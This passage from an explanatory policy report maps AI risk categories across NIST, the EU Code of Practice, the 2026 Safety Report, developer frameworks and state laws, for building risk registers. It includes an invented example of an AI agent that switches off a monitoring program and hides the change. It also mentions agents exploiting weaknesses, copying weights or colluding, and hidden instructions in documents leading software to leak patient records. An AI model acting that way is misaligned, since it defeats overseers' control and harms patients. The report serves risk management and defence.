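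NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the incident, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The same event can be both, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised use of physical machinery.

The definition overlaps with the Code's loss of control, and neither contains the other. The cases below show where they differ.

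| Event | Control incident? | Under the Code | Under the NIST Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent makes large payments that nobody authorised | Yes | Evidence about loss of control | No category |
| Hidden instructions in a document lead a chatbot to send patient records to an attacker | No, because an attacker directed it | Evidence of a security weakness | Information Security and Data Privacy |
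| A company cannot switch off an obedient system because too much depends on it | No, because the system did nothing uninstructed | Arguably loss of control | Human-AI Configuration, in part |

The last case is easy to overlook because an organisation could have no control incidents for years while becoming steadily less able to manage without its AI systems.

#### What the practices add

The guidance contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. In the first stage, the agencies tell organisations to give agents only the access they need, state the limits of each task clearly, and build ways to stop an agent quickly. They also recommend drills and a scale for rating the severity of incidents.

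Two of the practices' technical controls address collusion and self-replication, sources of risk that appear in the Code's Appendix 1.3 but not in the Profile. The agencies advise organisations to restrict communication between agents, so that agents cannot coordinate without permission, and to watch for channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights.

The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in their surroundings. That advice makes it hard to argue that the risk is still too speculative for NIST's list.

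*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models. The agencies recommend limiting network access, where possible, to a list of approved destinations. AISI's exercise would have fallen short of this guidance because AISI had left the internet open. Anthropic notes that this was AISI's standard practice for cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

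In 2024 NIST wrote that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. The new practices also include coordinating with the people an incident affects, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. These steps are voluntary, whereas signatories of the Code commit to reporting serious incidents to the AI Office.

#### The workshop report

NIST has also published an internal report, IR 8621, on a workshop it held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Its scope is therefore broader than control incidents, but it mainly records what participants said about current practice and its gaps.

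NIST's areas for future work include new resources for model developers, a clearer division of responsibility between those who develop, deploy and use AI, and an update of SP 800-61, its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Organisations that already base their incident plans on SP 800-61 may therefore eventually find advice on AI there, without consulting the Profile.

Neither document amends the Profile. A company that claims to follow NIST on loss of control should name the October 2026 practices, since the Profile has no such category. A crosswalk should list the practices as a separate, dated entry and note that NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, so a hospital that uses an agent may find parts of them useful.

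### Labour markets

NIST has no category for risks to labour markets, although the Profile gives them as an example of risks that extend beyond any single organisation. The same passage also gives the example of many organisations relying on the same model, which NIST included under Harmful Bias or Homogenization. Breadth alone therefore does not explain why NIST left labour markets off the list.

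None of NIST's suggested actions specifically addresses job losses. The closest is to assess how AI-generated content might affect different social, economic and cultural groups. Another action mentions "labor practices", but that refers to how suppliers treat their workers.

The Code doesn't name labour markets either. The closest it comes is "economic security", one of the examples developers must consider when they screen for further risks. Job losses would be more likely to qualify than most everyday harms, because a weak model cannot replace an experienced programmer. A developer could still argue that nobody can tell how many job losses one model has caused.

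OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set no thresholds for labour-market disruption. Of the four lists, only the 2026 Safety Report has a full entry on it.

The evidence on how AI affects employment is much better than it was in 2024, but it is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. This means that AI could perform or assist with some of the tasks in those jobs, not that the jobs will disappear. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment.

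Studies of particular groups found larger effects:

- Four months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2%, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.
- Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.
- In the US, employment in the most exposed occupations fell among younger workers, while it held steady or rose among older ones.
- British firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts.

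These findings are compatible. If firms stop hiring trainees but keep their existing staff, total employment may barely change for several years, while new graduates have a much harder time finding work. But the studies do not prove that AI was responsible. Most measure which jobs AI could affect, because data on who actually uses it are scarce, and other economic changes in the same years may also have reduced junior hiring.

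Economists disagree even more about the future. Some expect modest effects, with new kinds of work replacing the old. Others argue that wages and employment would fall significantly if AI came to outperform people at nearly all tasks. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will ever do so at a lower cost than human workers, a question that can't be settled with past employment figures.

Under NIST's own rule, labour-market disruption could now reasonably have its own category, because several studies have found a problem among junior workers and freelance writers. Uncertainty about the size of the effect should not rule it out, since NIST included Environmental Impacts without an agreed way to measure them.

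A category would also give employers practical steps to take. A hospital that buys transcription software can decide whether its secretaries will lose their jobs or move to other work, and record that decision. No hospital can control the national labour market, but the effects on that market come partly from many such decisions.

### Concentration of power

AI could concentrate power if a few companies or governments controlled systems that everyone else needed, or used them to do work that once required the cooperation of many people. A government that needs thousands of officials to carry out an order depends to some extent on their consent, and that check would be weaker if AI systems could do the same work.

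This risk can arise even when the AI system does exactly what its owner wants, unlike the "power-seeking" in Appendix 1.3, where a model acquires influence that its operators did not intend. A crosswalk that matched the two because both contain the word "power" would confuse a malfunction with a political problem.

None of the four lists fully covers concentration of power. The European Commission's Code includes it as an example of a risk to screen for, so developers have to consider it. The 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues has no chapter on it, though India's technology minister mentions it in a foreword. The report does discuss the related question of whether AI could shift income from workers to the owners of companies that develop or use AI.

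NIST's warning about shared errors, where it calls widely used models potential "single points of failure", is the closest it comes to addressing the power a model's owner could gain. An error-free model would remove the worry about shared errors but could give its owner even more power.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no threshold specifically for concentration of power, although their thresholds for automated research are relevant to it. A company that automated its research before its competitors could gain a lead they might never close. A developer that screened for this risk under the Code would have to judge whether its own success endangered society, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that it did not. Concentration of power therefore needs outside assessment more than most other risks on these lists.

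There is also less evidence about how AI changes the balance of power in a country than about how it affects jobs. Nobody has run a trial of this, and the most worrying scenarios depend on systems more capable than those studied so far. NIST could fairly exclude the risk under its current rule. Developers that sign the Code have less freedom to exclude it, because they have agreed to consider current trends in research and adoption when they look for systemic risks.

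## The complete table and how to build one risk register from it

None of NIST's twelve categories exactly matches an item in the Code, the 2026 Safety Report or a leading developer's framework. Three overlap with the Code's specified systemic risks, and most of the others correspond to something elsewhere in the Code. The full table below can be the basis for a single risk register, which records each risk, its safeguards and the person responsible for it.

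### The complete table

As in the earlier tables, "broader" means that NIST's category is wider, and "candidate" means an example for screening in Appendix 1.1 of the Code. The European Commission does not define those examples, so their relation to NIST's categories cannot be precise. The last column covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and includes other companies where they differ.

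| NIST category | The Code (2025) | Safety Report (2026) | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN Information or Capabilities | Overlapping: CBRN | Broader: biological and chemical risks | Broader: all three |
| 2. Confabulation | None; a risk source, and false content is a candidate | Narrower: reliability challenges | None |
| 3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Candidate | Overlapping slightly: AI-generated content and criminal activity | None |
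| 4. Data Privacy | Candidate | None | None |
| 5. Environmental Impacts | Candidate | None | None |
| 6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Bias: candidate and risk source. Homogenization: none | None | None at the three; Nvidia and Cohere list discrimination |
| 7. Human-AI Configuration | Candidate, through public mental health | Overlapping: risks to human autonomy | None |
| 8. Information Integrity | Overlapping: harmful manipulation | Overlapping: influence and manipulation | Overlapping: Google DeepMind. None: OpenAI, Anthropic |
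| 9. Information Security | Broader: cyber offence | Broader: cyberattacks | Broader: OpenAI, Google DeepMind. None: Anthropic |
| 10. Intellectual Property | None; broader than the Copyright chapter | None | None |
| 11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Candidate | Overlapping: AI-generated content and criminal activity | None at the three; Cohere lists child sexual exploitation |
| 12. Value Chain and Component Integration | None; overlaps with the Transparency chapter | None | None |

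A working register should split rows 1, 6 and 9, because each combines two subjects that the other lists treat differently. It also needs rows for the risks that have no NIST category.

| Risk | The Code (2025) | Safety Report (2026) | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk | Chapter | Thresholds for misalignment at Google DeepMind and Anthropic; research categories at OpenAI |
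| Automated AI research | Risk source | Part of the loss of control chapter | Thresholds at all three |
| Labour-market disruption | Candidate at most, through economic security | Chapter | None |
| Concentration of power | Candidate | No chapter | None |
| Non-human welfare | Candidate | No chapter | None |

The three companies in the last column are atypical in some respects. METR tabulated the threats in 12 developers' policies in December 2025. All except Cohere's named biological or chemical weapons, six covered automated AI research, and only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's listed manipulation.

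Tables like these go out of date quickly. METR's entry for Anthropic describes version 2.2 of the policy, which included cyber operations, but the table above uses Anthropic's version 3.4, in force since July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the Code's Measure 2.1 with eight developers, also uses version 2.2.

### Counting the matches

The number of NIST categories with a counterpart in the Code depends on what counts as a counterpart. Under the strict rule, only the four specified systemic risks count. The loose rule adds the examples in Appendix 1.1, the risk sources in Appendix 1.3 and the Copyright chapter.

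| What counts as a match | NIST categories it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| An equal item | None | 0 |
| Shared content with a specified systemic risk | CBRN; Information Integrity; Information Security | 3 (strict count) |
| An example in Appendix 1.1 | Dangerous Content; Data Privacy; Environmental Impacts; Harmful Bias; Human-AI Configuration; Obscene Content | 9 |
| A risk source in Appendix 1.3 | Confabulation | 10 |
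| The Copyright chapter | Intellectual Property | 11 (loose count) |

The strict count is therefore three of twelve, or 25%, and the loose count is eleven of twelve, or 92%. The strict count includes only the NIST subjects that every signatory must fully assess. The loose count includes every subject the Code touches on, most of which a developer may screen out.

The higher figure is the share of NIST's categories that appear somewhere in the Code, so a company should not use it to claim that its NIST register "covers 92% of the Code". The figure would be just as high if the Code contained a hundred other risks that NIST does not list.

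To find out what a NIST register would miss, the company has to count in the other direction:

- **The Code:** NIST has at least a partial match for three of the four specified systemic risks. The exception is loss of control.
- **The 2026 Safety Report:** NIST has at least a partial match for six of the eight risks. The exceptions are loss of control and labour market impacts.

Developers' scores are lower. Google DeepMind's framework has counterparts for three NIST categories, OpenAI's for two and Anthropic's for one. According to METR's table, Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, so it also scores three. But Google DeepMind's and Cohere's frameworks share only the Information Security category, so frameworks with equal scores can cover very different risks.

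### Cells open to dispute

Several cells depend on judgements that another careful mapper might make differently, and some of them change the counts.

- **Human-AI Configuration and the Code.** If an AI companion designed to foster dependence counts as harmful manipulation, the strict count is four.
- **Intellectual Property and the Code.** The Copyright chapter sets duties and is not a list of risks, so a mapper could reasonably leave it out. For a developer that did not sign it, such as xAI, the loose count should be ten.
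- **Value Chain and the Code.** The Commission lists a lack of appropriate model transparency as a source of systemic risk. A mapper who thinks this includes untraceable components, or who counts the Transparency chapter, would reach twelve.
- **CBRN and the Code.** The relation is "overlapping" only because the Code also covers accidents. A mapper interested solely in deliberate attacks would write "broader", which doesn't affect the count.
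- **Dangerous Content and the Safety Report.** The overlap is slight. Removing it would reduce the number of NIST categories with a match in the 2026 edition from seven to six. The count in the other direction would not change, because NIST's category on obscene and abusive content matches the same chapter.

The most important result, that NIST has no category for loss of control, does not depend on any of these choices.

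### Register 1: a model developer that must meet the Code

A developer whose register has one row for each NIST category needs to add a row for loss of control if it signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It can keep the rows for CBRN, Information Integrity and Information Security, but should add the Commission's narrower definitions beside NIST's.

The other nine rows are a useful starting point for screening, but the developer must also consider risks such as major accidents, threats to economic security and concentration of power. It should record why it includes or excludes each candidate, because Measure 7.3 requires its report to the AI Office to describe how the developer identified risks.

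The register also needs more information about each systemic risk. NIST suggests some related actions, so the developer may already have part of it.

| Requirement in the Code | What a NIST-based register may contain | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios (Measure 2.2) | Threat modelling | Scenarios for every systemic risk, including loss of control |
| Estimates (Measure 3.4) | Likelihood and magnitude of impacts | Probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk |
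| Tiers (Measure 4.1) | Minimum thresholds for approving a release | Measurable tiers that refer to model capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached |
| Timelines (Measure 1.1) | No direct counterpart | An estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Responsibilities (Measure 8.1) | Documented roles | Separate responsibility for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance |

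NIST's idea of a tier is much wider than the Commission's. NIST suggests setting tiers using factors that include psychological effects on users and dependence on other IT systems. These are sensible for a company to consider, but a tier that describes only users' distress would not meet Measure 4.1 for a specified risk, because it does not describe what the model can do.

#### A loss-of-control row

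In an invented example, a developer uses an AI agent to maintain its training software. The agent switches off a monitoring program because it slows the work, then hides the change. Three weeks later, staff discover that they no longer know which of the agent's other changes are safe to reverse.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | The company loses reliable control of the agent and has to stop training |
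| Sources | Ability to evade oversight; misalignment with human intent; access to important systems |
| Tier | The model hides a forbidden change from the company's monitors in at least 10% of a fixed set of tests |
| Probability | 2–5% a year |
| Severity | €20–100 million |
| Timeline | 60% chance of reaching the tier within nine months |
| Safeguards | Restricted permissions, and a separate monitor that the agent cannot change |

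The 10% figure makes the tier measurable, but 9% is not necessarily safe. The developer still has to justify the threshold and leave a safety margin. The Commission also accepts qualitative estimates, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. Using them may be more honest when there is little evidence about how often such an event would happen.

Someone must also be responsible for the row. Under the arrangement the Commission presumes sufficient, a head of research or product could manage the risk, and a different executive would monitor that work. A board committee would oversee both, and an internal audit team could check that the process was adequate.

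The developer should also add reporting deadlines to the register, so that no one has to look them up during an incident. After learning of its model's involvement, it normally has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of storage), and ten days to report a death.

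### METR's sample framework as a model

A developer can base the structure of the merged document on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer, last updated in November 2025. It combines the Code with common elements of companies' existing policies and SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law.

Its most useful feature is a key that marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53, and which directly from neither. A register could have a similar column. If the Commission amended Measure 4.1, for instance, the company could find every affected entry without rereading the whole document.

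In the sample, the developer always assesses the Code's four specified risks, then selects others using a screening test similar to the Code's own. Anyone building a NIST-based register can apply that test to the NIST categories those four risks don't cover.

An older version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which follows the third draft of the Code, is helpful for individual rows. For most risks it gives an unacceptable level of capability, a justification, some scenarios, possible tests, and the intended safeguards and their limitations. One of its cyber scenarios is a ransomware campaign that causes more than $10 billion of damage. The safeguards include identity checks for users who want advanced cyber capabilities, but METR notes that a user could split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and send them to several models.

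The cyber threshold shows how a vague tier can become measurable. In the older version, the model can carry out attacks with the sophistication and scale "typically associated with nation-state cyber operations". By August 2025, METR had added a test that developers can check, which a model meets if it solves, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer should also check whether its models have already passed that level, in which case it needs a higher tier.

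The older version puts automated AI research under loss of control, which combines the developers' category with the Commission's. This is practical, but in one of the scenarios, malicious people use a model to train other dangerous models. That is misuse, and it could happen even if the first model obeyed every instruction. A register should link this scenario to the weapons or cyber row, depending on the harm.

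Copying the sample unchanged would be a mistake:

- METR says that it may not fully comply with the Code or SB 53, and does not believe it is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Signatories of the Code promise a state-of-the-art framework.
- The older version excludes radiological weapons from its CBRN threshold because METR expects a successful attack to cause few deaths. The Code includes them.
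- The older version also warns that scores on its suggested public tests have no clear relation to real-world harm.
- Neither version sets out to cover NIST's twelve categories, so the company would have to add them.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. A mapping to NIST's guidance could form part of that description.

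### Register 2: a hospital that relies on its supplier

Suppose a hospital buys software that summarises patients' records and a chatbot that answers their questions. The hospital's only risk document is the frontier safety framework of the company that trained the underlying model. Google DeepMind's framework has no counterpart for nine of the twelve NIST categories, OpenAI's has none for ten, and Anthropic's has none for eleven.

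The supplier might not have a framework at all. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six organisations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments but had not yet published a framework. The hospital should also find out who trained the model, because the company that sold the software may have built it on another developer's model.

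The table lists the rows the hospital needs most urgently. The safeguards follow actions NIST suggests in the Profile, and the owners are examples.

| NIST category | What could happen | Safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | A summary omits a patient's allergy and invents a diagnosis | Compare a sample of summaries with the original records | Clinical safety lead |
| Human-AI Configuration | A doctor approves summaries without reading the records | Track how often staff correct the software, and retrain them if they stop checking | Medical director |
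| Data Privacy | The chatbot reveals one patient's test results to another | Monitor its answers for personal data | Data protection officer |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Summaries contain more errors for patients who speak a minority language | Measure errors separately for each group | Head of quality |
| Information Security | Hidden instructions in a referral letter make the software send records to an attacker | Test the software regularly with simulated attacks | Head of IT security |
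| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | The chatbot encourages a distressed patient to harm himself | Test crisis conversations and pass them to a person | Head of mental health |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | The supplier replaces the model and errors increase | Require notice of changes, and keep a manual process ready | Head of procurement |

The first row follows NIST's example, in which a false summary of patient information leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. A general accuracy figure from the supplier is not enough for this row, because a summary with 99 correct statements out of 100 could still be dangerous if the wrong one concerned an allergy.

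The supplier contract should cover most of the Value Chain row. NIST advises buyers to seek clear terms on who is liable for incidents and for changes to the system, notice of serious incidents that arise from third-party data or systems, and guaranteed response times for critical support. NIST also suggests rehearsing the response to a supplier's failure, which a hospital could do by working without the software for a day.

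The hospital needs only short entries for the other five NIST categories. It can ask the supplier about energy use and copyright, check for false statements in leaflets that staff write with AI, and, if the software can produce images, confirm that it blocks abusive ones. For CBRN, the hospital can cite the supplier's framework with its version and date, because it can't realistically test whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

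A short row for loss of control is also worthwhile if the software can act without approval. The hospital can limit what the software may change and make sure staff know how to switch it off.

Some of these safeguards may already exist under other names. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links the Profile to a general catalogue of controls, using the relations in IR 8477. It can help an IT department find controls it already has, but it does not match the twelve categories to the Code or any other list of risks.

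### How a merged register goes wrong

#### Double counting

Suppose the hospital's software produces 12 made-up doses in a year and nurses trust all of them. If staff enter each error under both Confabulation and Human-AI Configuration and then add up the rows, they will count 24 incidents instead of 12. A privacy leak could appear three times, because NIST's footnote places Data Privacy in all three of its groups. The 2026 Safety Report (Bengio et al.) also acknowledges that its categories are not mutually exclusive.

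The remedy is to give each event a number and one main row, usually the row whose owner can do most to prevent a repeat. Other rows can refer to the event without adding it to their totals, but each still needs its own safeguard.

#### One score for unlike harms

Many registers rate likelihood and severity from one to five and multiply the two scores. A chatbot that often gives patients the wrong appointment time might score five for likelihood and one for severity. A supplier's model that helps someone release a pathogen might score one for likelihood and five for severity. Both risks get a combined score of five, although the first causes inconvenience and the second could kill thousands of people.

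Rough invented figures show how much this hides. A thousand wrong appointments at €50 each would cost €50,000. A 1-in-10,000 chance of €10 billion in damage has an expected cost of €1 million, 20 times as much, even without counting the deaths.

The register should therefore keep probability, severity and type of harm in separate columns. It can set a firm limit for catastrophic risks that good scores elsewhere cannot offset. The Code requires signatories to judge both each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable, so a good average does not make up for one unacceptable risk.

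NIST advises organisations to record the risks they cannot measure and explain why they cannot be measured. That is better than guessing a score, such as three out of five, which readers could mistake for a finding.

#### A row that nobody owns

Merging lists creates rows that belong to no existing department. For example, a hospital's model may go untested because procurement assumes that IT checks it, IT assumes that the supplier does, and the supplier considers the hospital responsible for how it uses the product.

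Each row needs one person with the authority to pause the system, a deputy for when that person is away, and a date for the next review. Naming a committee instead is seldom enough. If the supplier controls the safeguard, someone at the hospital should still be responsible for asking for evidence that it works.

Developers can have the opposite problem, where the risk's owner has a strong reason to call it acceptable. A head of product whose bonus depends on a launch should not be the only person who judges the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers with the Code's measures on release decisions and responsibilities, which gives a company some examples to consider alongside its own arrangements. The company should check the developers' current policies before copying any of them.

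## Whether the lists are converging

The lists increasingly include the same few catastrophic risks but do not set the same limits for them. Biological and chemical weapons appear on nearly every list, and cyberattacks and loss of control appear on most. Laws in the EU, California and New York account for much of the recent agreement. In their voluntary frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped some risks that Google DeepMind still covers.

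"Convergence" could mean several things, and the evidence differs for each:

| What would count | Evidence up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The same risks named | Strong for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, growing for loss of control, weak for manipulation |
| The same definitions | California and New York share one; most others differ |
| The same thresholds | California and New York share theirs; developers set their own |
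| One document relying on another | Increasingly common, mostly in documents that companies write for regulators |

### Which risks developers name

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to test their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. In August, METR noted that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies. Four more companies joined the commitments later, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework.

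The Seoul commitments helped make these frameworks common, but they are weak evidence of agreement about the risks, because a company that promises to test for "severe risks" can still decide which risks are severe.

A better test is to count how many of the 12 developers name each risk. The 2025 figures below come from METR's table of the threats in each policy. The 2026 figures update them for Anthropic, which has rewritten its policy, and for Meta, which the Future of Life Institute credits with provisions on loss of control. The entries for the other ten developers date from December 2025, so later revisions could change the totals slightly.

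| Risk | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | 10 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomy | 5 | 7 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 |
| Radiological or nuclear weapons | 6 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 |
| Discrimination | 2 | 2 |

The cyber figures use a loose standard for inclusion. They include Cohere, which names malware but no other cyber risk, and the 2025 figure includes Anthropic, whose policy then mentioned cyber operations but set no formal threshold for them. For OpenAI, the figures cover only its Preparedness Framework. Adding its Frontier Governance Framework would raise the count for loss of control to eight, for radiological or nuclear weapons to six and for manipulation to three.

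Eleven companies name biological or chemical weapons, but they read and borrow from one another, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than eleven separate investigations reaching the same conclusion would be. As summarised in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), Meta's criteria for including a risk are nearly the same as OpenAI's, except that Meta does not require the risk to be measurable. If Meta overlooked a danger because of its criteria, OpenAI could easily have overlooked it too.

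#### Domains that developers added and dropped

The three companies that published first have revised their lists in different directions.

| Developer | Earlier list | Added since | Dropped or moved since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | AI self-improvement as a category of its own | Persuasion dropped; nuclear and radiological weapons and other forms of autonomy moved to research categories |
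| Google DeepMind | February 2025: CBRN, cyberattacks, machine-learning research, deceptive alignment | Harmful manipulation; a wider misalignment category | None |
| Anthropic | May 2025: CBRN, automated AI research, cyber operations | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Nuclear and radiological weapons; cyber operations |

In December 2025 all three companies named biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, so only two of those risks now have thresholds at all three companies. The set of risks shared by the leading developers therefore shrank, even though far more companies had frameworks than in 2023.

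The lists disagree most clearly about manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later. Both companies had access to much the same research, so they probably disagree about what a framework is for.

The companies have moved closer together on misalignment. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now both set thresholds for it, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for loss of control.

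Companies can also converge by weakening their promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A table of risk names would not show this change, because a company can keep a risk on its list while promising to do less about it.

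### California and New York share a definition

Convergence is strongest between two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both concern "catastrophic risk" and set the same numerical thresholds.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations of training compute | The same |
| "Large" developers, which have extra duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
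| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | The same |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The match is deliberate. The July 2025 *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes an earlier version of the New York bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. New York then amended the law. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law's compute and revenue thresholds are now the same as California's.

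A risk must also arise in one of a few ways to count as catastrophic in New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026):

- The model gives expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
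- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These correspond to three of the Code's four specified systemic risks, but not to the fourth, harmful manipulation. A campaign that distorted a national election without injuring anyone or damaging property would fall outside the state definition.

New York is preparing to enforce the law. It opened a registration portal in November, and developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

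The states and the EU still differ on which models they cover and how quickly developers must report incidents. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU presumption but neither state law. If a developer lost control of a covered model and someone died, the developer would have 72 hours to tell New York but normally ten days to tell the EU's AI Office.

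The agreement between the states may not last. A second RAISE Act would take New York well beyond its current law. It would require independent audits and could limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Senate negotiators also drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the bill passed, its definition of risk could matter more than the one California and New York now share.

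### What the AI Action Plan could do to NIST's list

The main pressure on NIST's list to diverge from the others is the White House AI Action Plan's July 2025 instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST was still revising the parent framework in August 2026 and has not changed the Profile.

The effect on a crosswalk would depend on whether and how NIST applied the instruction to the Profile. If NIST dropped Information Integrity, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and Environmental Impacts, the number of its categories that overlap with the Code's specified systemic risks would fall from three of twelve to two of nine, because Information Integrity is the only NIST category that overlaps with harmful manipulation. NIST would also lose two subjects that EU developers must at least consider during screening.

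If NIST made a lighter edit, cutting misinformation from Information Integrity but keeping disinformation, the category would instead move closer to the Code's harmful manipulation, which does not cover honest mistakes. Nobody can tell from the instruction alone whether the match would improve or worsen, so a mapper would need to see the revised text.

A shorter NIST list would also look more like the developers' lists, since their frameworks rarely mention bias or the environment. That would be a poor kind of convergence, because it would come only from NIST dropping harms that the developers already leave out.

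NIST's October 2026 guidance on AI control incidents moved it closer to the Code on one frontier risk. The narrower scope of the Safety Report's 2026 edition moved it closer to the developers' lists. NIST's own revision could therefore change the comparison in several ways at once.

### The White House accord and the January standards

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, though a White House statement in December listed SpaceX instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both publish frontier safety frameworks, are not among the signatories.

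The accord names some risks. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The rest of the two-page text covers supervision by an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

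That selection resembles the developers' own lists. It includes biological and chemical threats and cyberattacks, but not manipulation or the everyday harms in NIST's Profile. The sentence on unintended hacking, which followed incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, covers part of the risk of loss of control, but it would not cover an agent that made unauthorised payments through an account it was allowed to use.

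In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

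The January commitment names no risks and calls for internal standards, so each company can write its own. Meta could require a control on chemical threats that Google did not, and both could still meet the deadline. An auditor who checked each company against its own standards would learn whether it had followed them, but not whether it was as careful as the others. The commitment also sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

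The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and those meetings may matter more for convergence than the January deadline. If they produced common definitions, the accord would provide something the Seoul commitments did not. Anthropic's standards will be an early sign of whether the lists are converging, because the company signed the accord, which names cybersecurity, but has no cyber threshold in its main policy.

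### Agreement on names, disagreement on thresholds

Two documents can use the same name for a risk and still differ on most actual cases. The first two rows below involve cyberattacks, a risk that the state laws, OpenAI and the Code all name.

| What could happen | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone carries out a sophisticated cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Catastrophic risk | Below its definition of severe harm | Probably cyber offence |
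| A criminal gang closely supervises a model through the same attack | Outside the definition, because people supervised the model | Below its definition of severe harm | Probably cyber offence |
| Chatbots distort a national election, and nobody is hurt | Outside the definition | Outside its categories | Harmful manipulation |

In the second row, the states count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas the Commission also counts help that a model gives to human attackers. A crosswalk that simply matched "cyberattack" to "cyber offence" would hide this difference.

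#### Thresholds for biological weapons

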